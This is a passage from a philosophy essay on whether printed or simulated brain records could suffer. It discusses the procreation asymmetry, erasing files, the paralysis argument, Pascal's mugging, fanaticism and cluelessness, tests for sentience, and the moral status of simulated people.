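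Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, defends the stronger version. He argues that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existence. Similarly, you should keep the promises you make, but you don't have to make promises just so that you can keep them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that if someone's misery can count against creating her, her happiness should be able to count in favour, and that Frick has therefore built the asymmetry into his theory. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise his account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones. The philosopher Aaron explains the asymmetry by a more general principle, that we have moral reasons to prevent bad things but none to promote good ones. The technician would then have no moral reason to fill her disks, but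 we would also have no moral reason to give a friend a treat unless the friend would otherwise be missing something.

People also disagree about whether creating Zeke would wrong him. On a common account of harm, an act harms you only if you would have been better off without it, and Zeke wouldn't have been better off without the button, because he wouldn't have existed. But he would have an obvious complaint about the suffering, and it would be odd to answer that he otherwise wouldn't have existed. Pummer and Frick both think there is a reason not to create a miserable person, for that person's own sake.

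The common account of harm does apply if the technician prints the file in order and could stop halfway. By then the person in the file has existed for five minutes, and printing the remaining pages would make things worse for her.

If the file came from a scan of Ann's brain while she had a toothache, any pain caused by printing it would belong to a new person who remembered being Ann, not to Ann herself. Ann could complain that nobody asked her permission to use the scan, but she couldn't consent to the pain on the new person's behalf.

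### Writing, copying, reading and erasing

To write out the agony file by hand, the technician would need help from a huge number of clerks, because a state number for one instant fills about 10¹¹ pages. No clerk's pages would describe a whole brain. But if the experience needs the complete number, any clerk could prevent it by refusing, so each clerk who knows what the number is has a reason to refuse, even if her own pages would hurt nobody. A clerk who thinks she is copying random digits hasn't done anything wrong, but the person who gave her the job has.

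If identical experiences count separately, copying a finished file adds a sufferer. Copies are hard to avoid on a computer, because opening a file copies it into memory and emailing it can leave copies on several machines. Moving a file to another disk usually means copying it and deleting the original, which might create one sufferer and destroy another. If identical experiences count only once, none of this adds any pain.

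Looking at the digits computes nothing about the brain, so forbidding it would be strange. But a reader who does the arithmetic is running the simulation. If that can hurt somebody, she should stop when she reaches the agony. Stopping doesn't leave the simulated person in pain, because nothing happens to that person between calculations.

Stopping could still be a loss for that person if the later pages record her recovery and many happy years. On Frick's view, the reader had no duty to create those years for someone who didn't exist. But once the reader has calculated the first few minutes, there is someone she could benefit. The reader could skip the agony, copy the first state after it and calculate from there. The person would then remember an agony that she never went through in this calculation.

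Erasing a file is the hardest case, because people who agree that the file involves a mind can disagree about what erasing it would do.

| What the inscription is | What erasing it does |
|---|---|
| Something that keeps a pain going for as long as it exists | Ends the pain |
| A person who has stopped and could be started again | Kills her, if there is no other copy |
| A description of a pain that is over or exists outside time | Nothing to anybody |

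If the pain lasts as long as the ink does, burning the page helps the mind by ending its pain. The technician should burn it quickly, and should also find and destroy any backups.

If the file is a stopped person, deleting the only copy takes away whatever future that person could have had. Yudkowsky has a similar worry in *Nonperson Predicates* about computer models of people so detailed that they are people themselves, "who die when they are disproven." One participant in a forum discussion thought that halting, saving and restarting a simulation did no harm, but that if nobody restarted it and the disk decayed in a landfill, the harm came when the information was no longer recoverable. On that view, the technician might have to look after the disk indefinitely, even if she never intended to restart the simulation.

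Another participant thought that deletion harms nobody. He compared ending a simulation to switching off a computer after it has printed the first 47,397,123 digits of π, which has no effect on π. Computationalists who think a saved file is only a record don't have to believe that pain exists outside time to agree that deleting a finished recording of agony hurts nobody. But they might still think the last saved state could be continued.

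*Can't Unbirth a Child* advises powerful people to avoid doing things they can't undo. This is a good reason not to create the file, because anyone can create it later, but deleting it may not put things back as they were. The advice is less helpful once the file exists, because deleting the only copy can't be undone either. If the file records ten minutes, the technician could delete everything except the last state. Somebody could then continue the person's life from there, perhaps with a pleasant eleventh minute. But if a single state keeps a pain going for as long as it is on the disk, preserving the person this way would leave her in pain.

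### The man who prints a number out of cruelty

Victor wants somebody to suffer, so he prints a number that he believes will make that happen. But printed digits turn out to have no effect on anyone's experience. Did he do anything wrong?

According to *act consequentialism*, the right act is the one that produces the most value. On that view, Victor's act was wrong mainly because it wasted paper. An act consequentialist can still say that we should watch him, because next time he might try something that works. *Deontology* quotes Peter Railton's description of *subjective consequentialism*, the view that people should try to work out which act would do the most good and then do it. Victor clearly fails this test, since he tried to work out which act would do harm.

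*Intending Versus Foreseeing Harm* (1998) argues that moral constraints, such as the one against killing innocent people, must rest on a principle of not intending harm. Victor broke that principle even though nobody got hurt. In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Nye sides with philosophers who deny that what we may do depends on our intentions. If it does depend on them, Victor would have to stop printing his file, but a neighbour who printed the same file for wallpaper because she liked the pattern would not. It is hard to see why, since they would be doing the same thing with the same results.

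But we can criticise Victor without deciding whether he was allowed to press the button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) separates theories about which choices are right from theories about what kind of person to be. It is bad to be someone who wants strangers to be in agony. That desire also distinguishes Victor from a novelist. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that people advise authors to be cruel to their characters, and wonders whether an imagined character could be detailed enough to be a person. A novelist usually wants a good story, and would presumably be horrified to learn that the character felt anything.

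Victor's case also differs from dangerous driving. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, argue that exposing another person to an unreasonable and foreseeable risk wrongs that person, even if nothing happens to them. A pedestrian whom a drunk driver narrowly misses can therefore complain. If ink can't suffer, Victor's printer never put anyone at risk, so any wrong he did has no victim and there is nobody he should apologise to.

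If platonism about minds is true, Victor made a different mistake. Like a man who prays for an earthquake in a distant country, not knowing that it happened last week, he wanted pain that is real but existed before he printed anything.

### Does the danger mean we should do nothing?

The technician could avoid harm by leaving one file alone, but the man adding up his bill has no similar way to avoid it if he can't tell which sums create sufferers. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), MacAskill and Mogensen consider people in a similar position, whose ordinary acts, such as driving to the supermarket, have distant effects.

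A few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child later that day, so there is a real chance that your trip will change who is born. The new person will eventually delay other people too, and the effects will spread. Some of the people who exist because of your trip will cause fatal car crashes, while others will save lives. You can't predict any of this, and the results of staying at home are just as unpredictable.

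MacAskill and Mogensen then add two principles accepted by many *non-consequentialists*, people who think that outcomes aren't all that matters. The first is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. The second is that the reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for giving someone an equally large benefit, which helps explain why you shouldn't run over one person while driving to rescue five from the tide. They also argue for a third principle of their own, that you have no stronger reason to benefit people yourself than to let others benefit them. For example, if you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five, you should hand it over.

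To illustrate the argument with made-up weights, suppose that harm you do counts as −3, harm you allow as −1, and a benefit as +1 whether you cause it or allow it. Suppose also that a harm and a benefit are equally likely.

| | If there is a harm | If there is a benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You drive to the supermarket | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| You stay at home | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The gap is the same for every unforeseen effect, so after a thousand of them, driving is 1,000 behind, and the benefit of getting milk is too small to make up for it. It follows that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd, and they use the argument to challenge the principles behind it, not to recommend inaction. They compare driving to rolling enchanted dice that are about as likely to kill someone as to save someone, and that pay you a dollar for rolling. Most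 non-consequentialists would presumably refuse to roll them.

Now suppose that every line you write creates either a mind in pain or a happy mind, with equal probability. Leaving the line blank creates nobody, so you don't need the distinction between doing and allowing. Not writing averages 0, and writing averages −1 because harming counts for more than benefiting. If there is no reason at all to create happy minds, writing averages −1.5.

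But it is hard to find an account of minds on which ordinary writing creates sufferers and stopping would help. If any code is allowed, avoiding writing prevents no suffering, because a blank page already encodes every mind under some code. Under a fixed code, a shopping list won't match a human brain state by accident, so ordinary writing would be dangerous only if writing a very short number could create a mind that suffers. A page of 3,000 random characters, at eight bits each, contains 24,000 bits. A particular four-bit state would appear about 1,500 times on such a page, but a particular 40-bit state would appear only about once in 46 million pages.

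Anyone who thinks four bits can be in agony therefore has to take the argument seriously, and some of the usual replies won't help them. James Lenman argued that we can ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this can't mean ignoring every outcome below some fixed probability, because a small risk of killing a million people is worse than the same risk of killing one. Lenman's exemption also doesn't cover someone who expects 1,500 sufferers a page, since they can foresee the suffering even without knowing which digits will suffer.

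Another reply is that you may not be doing harm if it comes about indirectly, through someone else's free choice or a very complicated chain of events. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms dealer can do harm by selling weapons to a murderous dictator. They also imagine a box with a button that kills someone through millions of hidden mechanisms, and say that whoever presses the button kills that person. Even if indirectness means the driver does no harm, it doesn't help the writer, because the supposed sufferer would be on the page.

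*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* describes Eric, who is on his way to rob a bank when you cut him off in traffic, so he robs it a few minutes late. In a sense you caused the later robbery, but you didn't harm its victims, since there would have been a robbery anyway. Similarly, the people you delay would probably have had children anyway, and those children would have had similar troubles. This seems a good defense of the driver, but not of someone who creates a suffering mind by writing a number, because nobody would have suffered there if the writer had left the page blank.

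In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) suggests that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when your behaviour, judged beforehand, doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. Driving to the supermarket is as likely to help any particular stranger as to hurt them, so the driver's −3 becomes −1 and the gap disappears. MacAskill and Mogensen had already argued against a related idea, using the example of an ambulance whose computer runs over a pedestrian whenever this would save more people on board. They think a town shouldn't buy such an ambulance even if it would make everyone there safer.

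It isn't clear what Unruh's view implies about a sufferer who exists only because someone wrote four digits. Before the person wrote them, nobody existed whose risk could increase. If this excused the writer, it might also excuse anyone who created a miserable stranger at random. A commenter on *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* raises a similar worry about factory-farmed animals. Each possible animal almost certainly won't exist, so it has only a very weak claim against the farmer, but that doesn't make it acceptable to create an animal that will probably have a bad life.

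The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) considers limiting the constraint to harms that we intend or use as a means. A man writing a shopping list doesn't want anyone to suffer and wouldn't gain anything from it. But he would still have to weigh the suffering he foresaw against the usefulness of the list, and 1,500 agonies would be a strong reason not to write it. The post also suggests that we may object more to doing harm when we can see or touch the victim, which would help explain why nobody feels bad about harming a digit. In a 2014 paper, Nye uses unpredictable "butterfly effects" to argue against every plausible constraint on harming that allows exceptions.

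MacAskill and Mogensen's own way out is to devote your life to improving the distant future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the benefits might then be large enough to justify the harms. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that a longer future could also contain suffering on an enormous scale, which anyone who gives harm much more weight than benefit should be afraid of causing. At best, this way out would permit the worried writer to write things that help future generations, but it would still forbid everyday writing such as shopping lists.

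### Can a morality be too demanding to be true?

If doing arithmetic were morally wrong, nearly everyone would do wrong nearly every day. Many people would take this as proof that the reasoning contained a mistake. The mistake could be in the moral principle or in the idea that numbers can suffer.

MacAskill and Mogensen have never seen much merit in the common objection that consequentialism would require people to give up almost everything for others. They point out that non-consequentialists can't use this objection if their only alternative to paralysis is an equally demanding life. They also mention that the most devout Jains take extraordinary precautions to avoid hurting any living thing. So a rule doesn't seem to be refuted just because it would be hard to follow.

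Philosophers have had a similar argument about *personites*. These are supposed to be things just like people, except that they last for only part of a person's life, such as the part of you that exists from Monday to Friday. Mark Johnston argues that if personites exist, they should matter morally as much as people do. Suppose he spends months learning Hungarian for a trip. A personite called Shorty goes through the boring studying but ends before the trip. Johnston thinks the existence of personites would wreck ordinary morality, and concludes that there are none.

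*Johnston versus Johnston* (2022) replies that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites matter as much as people. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* mentions a different reply, that even if an oracle told us the theory behind personites was true, we would still think that Johnston could study Hungarian and that his neighbour couldn't sign him up for classes without his consent. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* accepts that there may be more than one morally important being in each life, but argues that we can still keep our ordinary ethical thinking.

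The oracle's answer would be harder to ignore if it were about numbers. Shorty is part of a larger life that includes the trip, and the person living that life has chosen to study. A mind that suffers because someone printed a number has no larger life to make up for the pain, and it never agreed to it. If an oracle told us that printing a particular file always caused agony, we wouldn't keep printing it just because our moral habits formed before printers existed.

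How inconvenient a duty would be isn't evidence about whether the thing it would protect can feel pain. When surgeons learned that germs on their hands could kill patients, they had to wash much more often, but that was no reason to doubt that germs existed. If four-bit numbers could suffer, we would have an enormous problem, however much we wanted to keep using them for accounting.

There are better reasons to doubt that four bits can suffer. For a functionalist, pain roughly involves representing an injury, a body and an attempt to get away. Four bits are too few to do that, and they do nothing when someone writes them in a ledger. The idea that his sums suffer has so little support that the man with the restaurant bill can give it up without changing his beliefs about doing harm.

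## How should one act when the chance is tiny but not zero?

The man with the restaurant bill can reject the idea that his sums suffer without being certain that it is false. Even a slight doubt might be a reason to stop calculating, because if he is wrong, somebody might be in agony. Whether it is a reason depends on which mistake he might be making. The table compares four possibilities from the point of view of the technician, who has a file recording ten minutes of agony.

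| If this is true | Printing the file | Running the simulation | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any code will do, so every object already contains every mind | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | Whatever she would have done anyway |
| A static record is enough, but only in a natural code | Adds a pain | Adds a pain | Neither |
| An experience needs a process | Adds nothing | May add a pain | Print it if she likes, but not run it |
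| Experiences exist outside time, written or not | Adds nothing | Adds nothing, on Moravec's view | Whatever she would have done anyway |

The view that any mapping from physical states to computations counts would have no practical consequences, though it sounds the most alarming. If it were true, whatever we replaced a system with would contain the same suffering. In a forum discussion, Jessica Taylor responded to the worry that a single physical system could be simulating a sleepy cat under one mapping and the suffering of five holocausts under another, with no principled way to choose between them. Taylor looked for a rule that would settle which computations a system contains.

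So only one row of the table gives the technician a reason not to print, and none gives her a reason to print. If she has no use for a printed copy, she should not print the file, and she can decide this without knowing how likely each row is.

She does need to know whether the copy would be useful. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a record in a natural code is enough. The file is already on her disk, so even then a printed copy adds pain only if identical experiences count separately, which she thinks is 50% likely. That makes the chance of adding ten minutes of agony one in 200. On average, this is as bad as three seconds of certain agony, so she should ask whether she would put someone through that to get the copy. If she thought the chance was one in a million instead of 1%, the equivalent would be three ten-thousandths of a second.

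The man with the bill is in a different position. He would cause suffering only if a record were enough for an experience and his digits happened to match a mind in pain. The second condition is so unlikely that it hardly matters whether he gives the first a probability of 1% or 50%.

### Multiplying the chance by the harm

The technician was using *expected value*, which you get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This calculation can make very unlikely harms look serious. If writing something has a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of causing 10¹⁵ minutes of pain, the expected loss is 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵, or 1,000 minutes.

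But what matters for a decision is the difference between writing and not writing.

| What might happen | Expected value of writing | Expected value of not writing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing might cause the pain | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Writing might cause the pain, and is equally likely to cause as much happiness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pain is equally likely whether you write or not | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

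The last row applies if any code will do. The pain is as bad as in the first row, but you can't do anything about it.

The middle row comes to zero on the assumption that pain and happiness count equally. If harm counts for more than benefit, as it did in the paralysis argument, writing has a negative expected value again.

10¹⁵ minutes of pain is nearly two billion years of it. At a thousand brain states per second, a written record would fill about 6 × 10³⁰ pages, so nobody is going to write one casually. People who multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm often choose the two numbers separately. For written minds the two are linked, because a greater harm takes more digits to record, and a longer string of digits is harder to get right by chance.

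### A computer full of random bits

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch imagines someone using random quantum events to set every bit in a powerful computer's memory to 0 or 1. According to the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics, every possible result occurs in some branch of reality, so in some branches the memory holds a program for a person in agony, and switching the computer on runs it. Deutsch asks whether switching it on would be the worst crime ever committed, merely inadvisable because such branches are so rare, or innocent. The forum thread *The ethics of randomized computation* discusses his question.

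This is harder to dismiss than a page of random digits, because the computer runs the programs and so could hurt people even if experiences need a process. On the many-worlds interpretation, the agony actually happens in some branch.

One commenter didn't see why the rarity of these branches mattered, since every setting of the memory has the same *measure* (the many-worlds interpretation's counterpart to probability), and the branch we end up in is as rare as any single branch with a sufferer in it. Another replied that rolling 687 on a thousand-sided die is no more likely than rolling 1, but you still shouldn't expect a 1. Nearly all the settings are nonsense, so nearly all the measure belongs to branches where nobody suffers.

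The first commenter still objected that many empty branches don't help the person in agony. The reply was that we should weight each outcome by its measure, just as we would weight it by probability in a single world. A rare agony seems worse in many worlds only because we feel differently about a harm that is certain to happen somewhere. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, agrees that we should minimise expected suffering whether there is one world or many. He adds that extreme caution about one risk might not be the best way to do this, since other risks may be much larger.

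If you count a person in a rare branch fully because they suffer as much as anyone else, you have no reason to leave the computer switched off. As one commenter pointed out, if all that matters is that the probability isn't zero, you can't prevent the suffering, because almost any arrangement of matter has some tiny chance of occurring anyway.

A commenter estimated that the share of random memories that would run a mind in horrible agony halves with each extra bit needed to specify such a mind. They treated the harm as equivalent to losing a billion dollars, or about 2³⁰ dollars, so if the mind took 30 bits to specify, the expected cost would be about a dollar. Specifying a mind in agony would take more than 500 bits, and at 500 bits the expected cost is already about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ cents.

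A random program is much more likely to produce a mind than random digits on paper are, because it doesn't have to contain a brain state. It could be short and grow a brain from simple beginnings. But even if 10,000 bits (less than half a page of text) were enough, a given program of that length would come up only about once in 10³⁰¹⁰ attempts.

Deutsch's three answers leave out the possibility that switching the computer on would do more good than harm. A commenter who noticed this added that the memory's previous contents matter. Overwriting a simulated person in agony would be a rescue, overwriting a happy one would be wrong, and overwriting random bits with other random bits would make no difference. If the memory starts out blank, the commenter thought we should leave it blank, other things being equal, because pain tends to be more intense than pleasure and most random minds would be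 chaotic and fall apart almost at once. The commenter agreed that in practice the cost of the electricity would matter more.

Another participant suggested letting all the possible minds vote on whether to exist, and expected a large majority in favour. That majority doesn't seem to justify creating the minds that would vote against existing. If a thousand happy people wanted the technician to print their files, that wouldn't give her permission to print the agony file too.

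### Pascal gives away his wallet

A mugger can make tiny probabilities matter by raising the stakes. Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger.

The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times what is in it. Pascal thinks the chance that he will is perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger therefore offers 2,000 times as much, but Pascal says he is much less likely to keep this promise, since he probably doesn't have that kind of money.

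The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days of life for the wallet. Pascal thinks that twice as many happy days are exactly twice as good. He puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected 100 happy days, while the ten livres in the wallet are worth only one to him. Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

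Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objected when Pascal said that bigger promises were less likely to come true. Pascal could have said the same about promises of magic. If his confidence fell tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, raising the offer would never make it more attractive. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to consider that he might have miscalculated his expected values. Pascal might also consider that the next stranger could offer just as many happy days to people who had kept their wallets.

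Baumann's point works well against claims about paper. Suppose somebody says that a single sheet contains a quadrillion people in agony. Under an ordinary code, the sheet is far too small to hold even one person. Every extra person would have to come from the decoder, so the sheet's share of the content shrinks as the claimed number grows.

### Should we ignore tiny probabilities?

Many people would tell Pascal to ignore chances as small as 10⁻¹⁶. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that ignoring them causes worse problems than it solves. He defines *fanaticism* as the view that, however small a probability is and however good a guaranteed benefit is, a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough prize is better than the guarantee.

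Wilkinson's opening example happens to involve computed minds. You can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly save someone from dying of malaria, or spend it on research that has a tiny chance of letting people in the distant future run infinitely many blissful lives on an exotic form of matter. He assumes that these lives would be as valuable as ours. A fanatic funds the research, even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

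*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to refuse a much larger reward that is only slightly less likely. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems like a good trade, and so does the next, which offers 100 years and reduces the probability by another 0.1%. After 50,000 such trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

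Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. *Reckless* theories require you to take the whole series of trades. *Timid* theories allow you to refuse one, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight extra risk. The remaining theories imply that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last isn't better than the first.

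Beckstead and Thomas construct the same puzzle for suffering. If you would always accept a much longer torture in exchange for a slightly lower chance of being tortured, you end up preferring a tiny chance of an unimaginably long torture to a certain short one. If you would always refuse, you end up preferring a certain torture, however long, to even the smallest chance of a sufficiently worse one. You can avoid this by assuming there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, but they find that especially implausible, because extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

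Timid views also make our choices depend on things that we can't affect. If there is an upper limit on how good the world can be, then helping hundreds of millions of poor people might be nearly worthless because distant galaxies have already brought the total close to the limit. Wilkinson gives a stranger example about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history we know little about. With the right kind of uncertainty about how well life went there, even people who reject fanaticism have to prefer a particular long shot to a particular safe option. But they also know that if they found out how well life went there, they would stop preferring the long shot, whatever they learned.

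But there is a long tradition of ignoring very small probabilities, which Beckstead and Thomas trace to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a version of it, arguing that people with limited time can't be expected to tell a minute probability from zero. Wilkinson replies that if we tolerate small errors about zero, we should also tolerate small errors about the cutoff below which we ignore probabilities. Repeating this step would keep raising the cutoff until we could ignore everything.

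Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works if you gamble often enough, but each of us has only one life, which is too short to expect a win at odds like Pascal's. Wilkinson thinks this argument is more persuasive for selfish choices than for moral ones, because how the world goes depends on separate decisions by huge numbers of people, and with enough of them, some long shots will succeed.

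That reply doesn't carry over to printed minds, because Wilkinson relies on gambles that succeed or fail independently. Suppose 100 million people each print a file, and the chance that ink can suffer is one in ten million. Either all the printouts hurt somebody or none of them do, because they all depend on whether ink can suffer. The expected number of harmful printouts is ten, but printing more copies doesn't make it any more likely that somebody gets hurt.

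The effect of ignoring small probabilities also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. A person in agony could be in any of countless slightly different brain states, each with a minute probability. If we ignore each state separately, we ignore the agony even when it is certain to happen. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version that, except to break ties, ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, which together have less than some small probability.

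According to a forum *Summary* of her work, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring very small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging but doesn't justify neglecting the distant future. It doesn't give the technician much reason to ignore a one-in-200 chance either, because that is well above any cutoff people seriously propose. Nobody thinks we should ignore a one-in-200 chance of a plane crash, for example.

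Accepting fanaticism also doesn't make ordinary arithmetic dangerous. A fanatic believes that, however small a probability is, some harm would be large enough to outweigh it, but the arithmetic would still have to risk a harm that large. If random digits have one chance in 10 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁴ of matching a mind in pain, a match would have to harm something like that many people before the expected harm was worth worrying about.

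A fanatic could imagine that writing a 7 dooms infinitely many people, for reasons nobody has thought of, but could just as easily imagine that not writing a 7 dooms them.

### Having no idea which digits hurt

Ordinary actions often put us in this position. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines helping an old lady across the road. As in the paralysis argument, the small delay changes which children other people conceive, and so changes history in ways nobody can predict.

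These effects probably don't cancel out. If you toss a coin 10,000 times, taking a step forward for heads and a step back for tails, you will end up an average of about 80 steps from where you started, and the distance tends to grow with more tosses. So the unforeseen effects of helping the old lady are almost certainly much larger than the benefit to her, and could be good or bad.

Greaves argues that these unforeseen effects should still make no difference to your decision. You have no more reason to think that helping will lead to a better future than to think it will lead to a worse one, so you should give the two possibilities equal probability. The unforeseen effects then cancel in expected value, even though they won't cancel in fact. She calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

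The reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which says to give possibilities equal probabilities when your evidence doesn't favour any of them. James Lenman objected that the principle is false, and it does give contradictory answers if you use it carelessly. Suppose you know only that somebody will take a book with a plain cover from a shelf. The chance that the cover is red is a half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but much lower if you divide them into red, blue, green and so on. Greaves still thinks the principle is safe in cases like the old lady's, where it would clearly be a mistake to be 90% sure, for no reason, that helping would turn out badly.

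Somebody could misuse the principle on numbers in the same way, by treating "these digits suffer" and "these digits don't" as equally likely. That would give the digits on any shopping list a 50% chance of suffering. Counting the possible rows of digits is a better method, because we know how many there are and have no reason to think that we are more likely to write any particular row that suffers than any particular row that doesn't.

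In *complex* cluelessness, by contrast, we have evidence on both sides but don't know how to weigh it, so we can't treat the possibilities as symmetrical. Greaves thinks this problem is serious, particularly for people choosing between charities.

Choosing between two random numbers is a simple case, because any reason to fear that 4,817 hurts somebody applies equally to 4,818. Choosing between a random number and a blank page is less symmetrical if only writing can create minds. We also have some evidence about whether random minds would suffer more than they enjoyed, such as the commenter's claim that pain is more intense than pleasure. This choice may therefore involve complex cluelessness, but unless you think very short numbers can have experiences, a random number will practically never have any.

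Erasing the agony file is a better example of complex cluelessness. Depending on what the file is, erasing it could end a pain, kill a person or do nothing. There are arguments for both of the first two possibilities, and one would be a reason to erase the file while the other would be a reason to keep it. Printing the file doesn't involve cluelessness, because the technician knows what the file records and every consideration about its contents favors the same choice.

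*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, we may be unable to say whether to write 4,817 or 4,818. But we would have the same trouble deciding whether to cross the road, so cluelessness wouldn't be a reason to worry about numbers in particular.

### How likely does suffering have to be?

The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long suggest in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023) that we owe some consideration to anything that, given the evidence, has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. We can still give its interests less weight than if we were sure it was conscious.

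Whether a printed brain record passes the test depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. You might think there is a 20% chance that computationalism is true and, if it is, a 1% chance that a static record is enough. The printout then has a one-in-500 chance of being conscious, which is high enough to take into account. If you change the 1% to 0.1%, the chance falls to one in 5,000, which is low enough to ignore. Few people could say which percentage is closer to their own opinion. A page of random digits fails the test with either percentage, unless you also think that a natural code isn't necessary.

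Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), avoids numerical probabilities. He calls something a *sentience candidate* if the evidence implies a realistic possibility that it can feel, and if ignoring that possibility when making policy would be irresponsible. The evidence must also be good enough for us to identify what might harm it and to design and assess precautions. Crabs and octopuses qualify because people can study their nervous systems and behaviour. If something falls short but more research could plausibly change that, Birch calls it an *investigation priority*.

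A printout doesn't qualify under Birch's test. We could work out what its pain would be like, because we know what the digits record. But the only reason to think it feels anything is a chain of philosophical argument, and the main scientific theories of consciousness are about what brains do, not records of it. It isn't an investigation priority either, since nobody has suggested an experiment to test whether ink can suffer.

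The two tests can therefore give different answers about the same sheet of paper. Birch's seems better for lawmaking, because a legislator can't ban everything that a single philosopher thinks has a one in 500 chance of creating suffering. It is less suitable for the technician, who isn't making policy and loses almost nothing by leaving the file alone. Being unable to test whether something suffers is also a poor reason to conclude that it doesn't.

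### Threatening to hurt a copy

Someone who takes tiny chances of suffering seriously may be easy to blackmail. In the version of Pascal's mugging popular on LessWrong, according to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, the mugger threatens to simulate people and torture them unless you hand over your wallet. The post proposes committing in advance to ignore all threats and accept only trades that benefit both sides. A mugger who knows this has nothing to gain by threatening you. According to the post, this doesn't help with Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward.

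A short story posted on the forum makes the threat much more believable. A company scans the brain of a young man called Oren, and someone leaks the scan. Oren's father, Eli, built a secret backdoor into military software, and only he has the key. Kidnappers get the scan, phone Eli, let the copy of Oren speak to him, and demand the key. If he refuses, they will torture the copy for trillions of simulated hours, or millions of human lifetimes.

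Eli first refuses, because handing over the key would lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. But when he sees his son on the screen, he starts typing. The kidnappers have shown him the machine's source code to prove that it will stop if he hands over the key. Before he finishes, the copy begins to twitch and blink strangely. The company had hidden a safeguard in the program that wipes the kidnappers' copies of Oren. Eli stops typing and sets off to destroy the last copy.

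The kidnappers plan to run the simulation, and Eli can hear the copy talking, so anyone who gives computationalism a reasonable chance should take the threat seriously and not treat the probability of suffering as tiny. Even if Eli thought there was only one chance in a thousand that the copy could feel anything, the expected harm from a few million lifetimes of torture would still be thousands of lifetimes. A firm policy of ignoring threats might have discouraged the kidnappers from calling, but only if they knew about it and believed it. Once they have called, following the policy means letting them carry out the threat.

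If the kidnappers had only threatened to print the scan, most of the possibilities in the table would have given Eli no reason to give them the key. He would have to believe that a record in a natural code is enough for an experience and that an extra copy adds another experience. But somebody who believed that should have been horrified by the leak itself, because everyone who downloaded the file made a copy, and giving the kidnappers the key wouldn't delete those copies.

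## What follows for simulated agents?

If the technician decides that printing the agony file hurts nobody, she may have to say the same about running the simulation, since Denicola got from a running computer to a stack of paper in a few small steps. Whether she must depends partly on why simulated people would matter.

### Why simulated people might matter

Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that simulated people matter morally if they are conscious. He imagines a trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. Most people would spare the human, and Chalmers takes this as a sign that moral status depends on consciousness. He also thinks an accurate simulation of a brain would be conscious, for reasons similar to the argument about the surgeon and the chips. If so, simulated people would count as much as anyone else.

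In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend a principle of *substrate non-discrimination*. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting it to racism, because they think a brain's material matters no more in itself than skin colour. They add that how a being came to exist doesn't affect its moral status either, so a person whom engineers created from a file would have the same status as one born to parents.

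The principle covers only beings that have the same functions and the same experience. A printout does none of the things a brain does, so the principle doesn't protect it, even though ink is a material too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also point out that the principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious. We can use it to decide what we would owe a simulated person in pain, but not to find out whether she is in pain.

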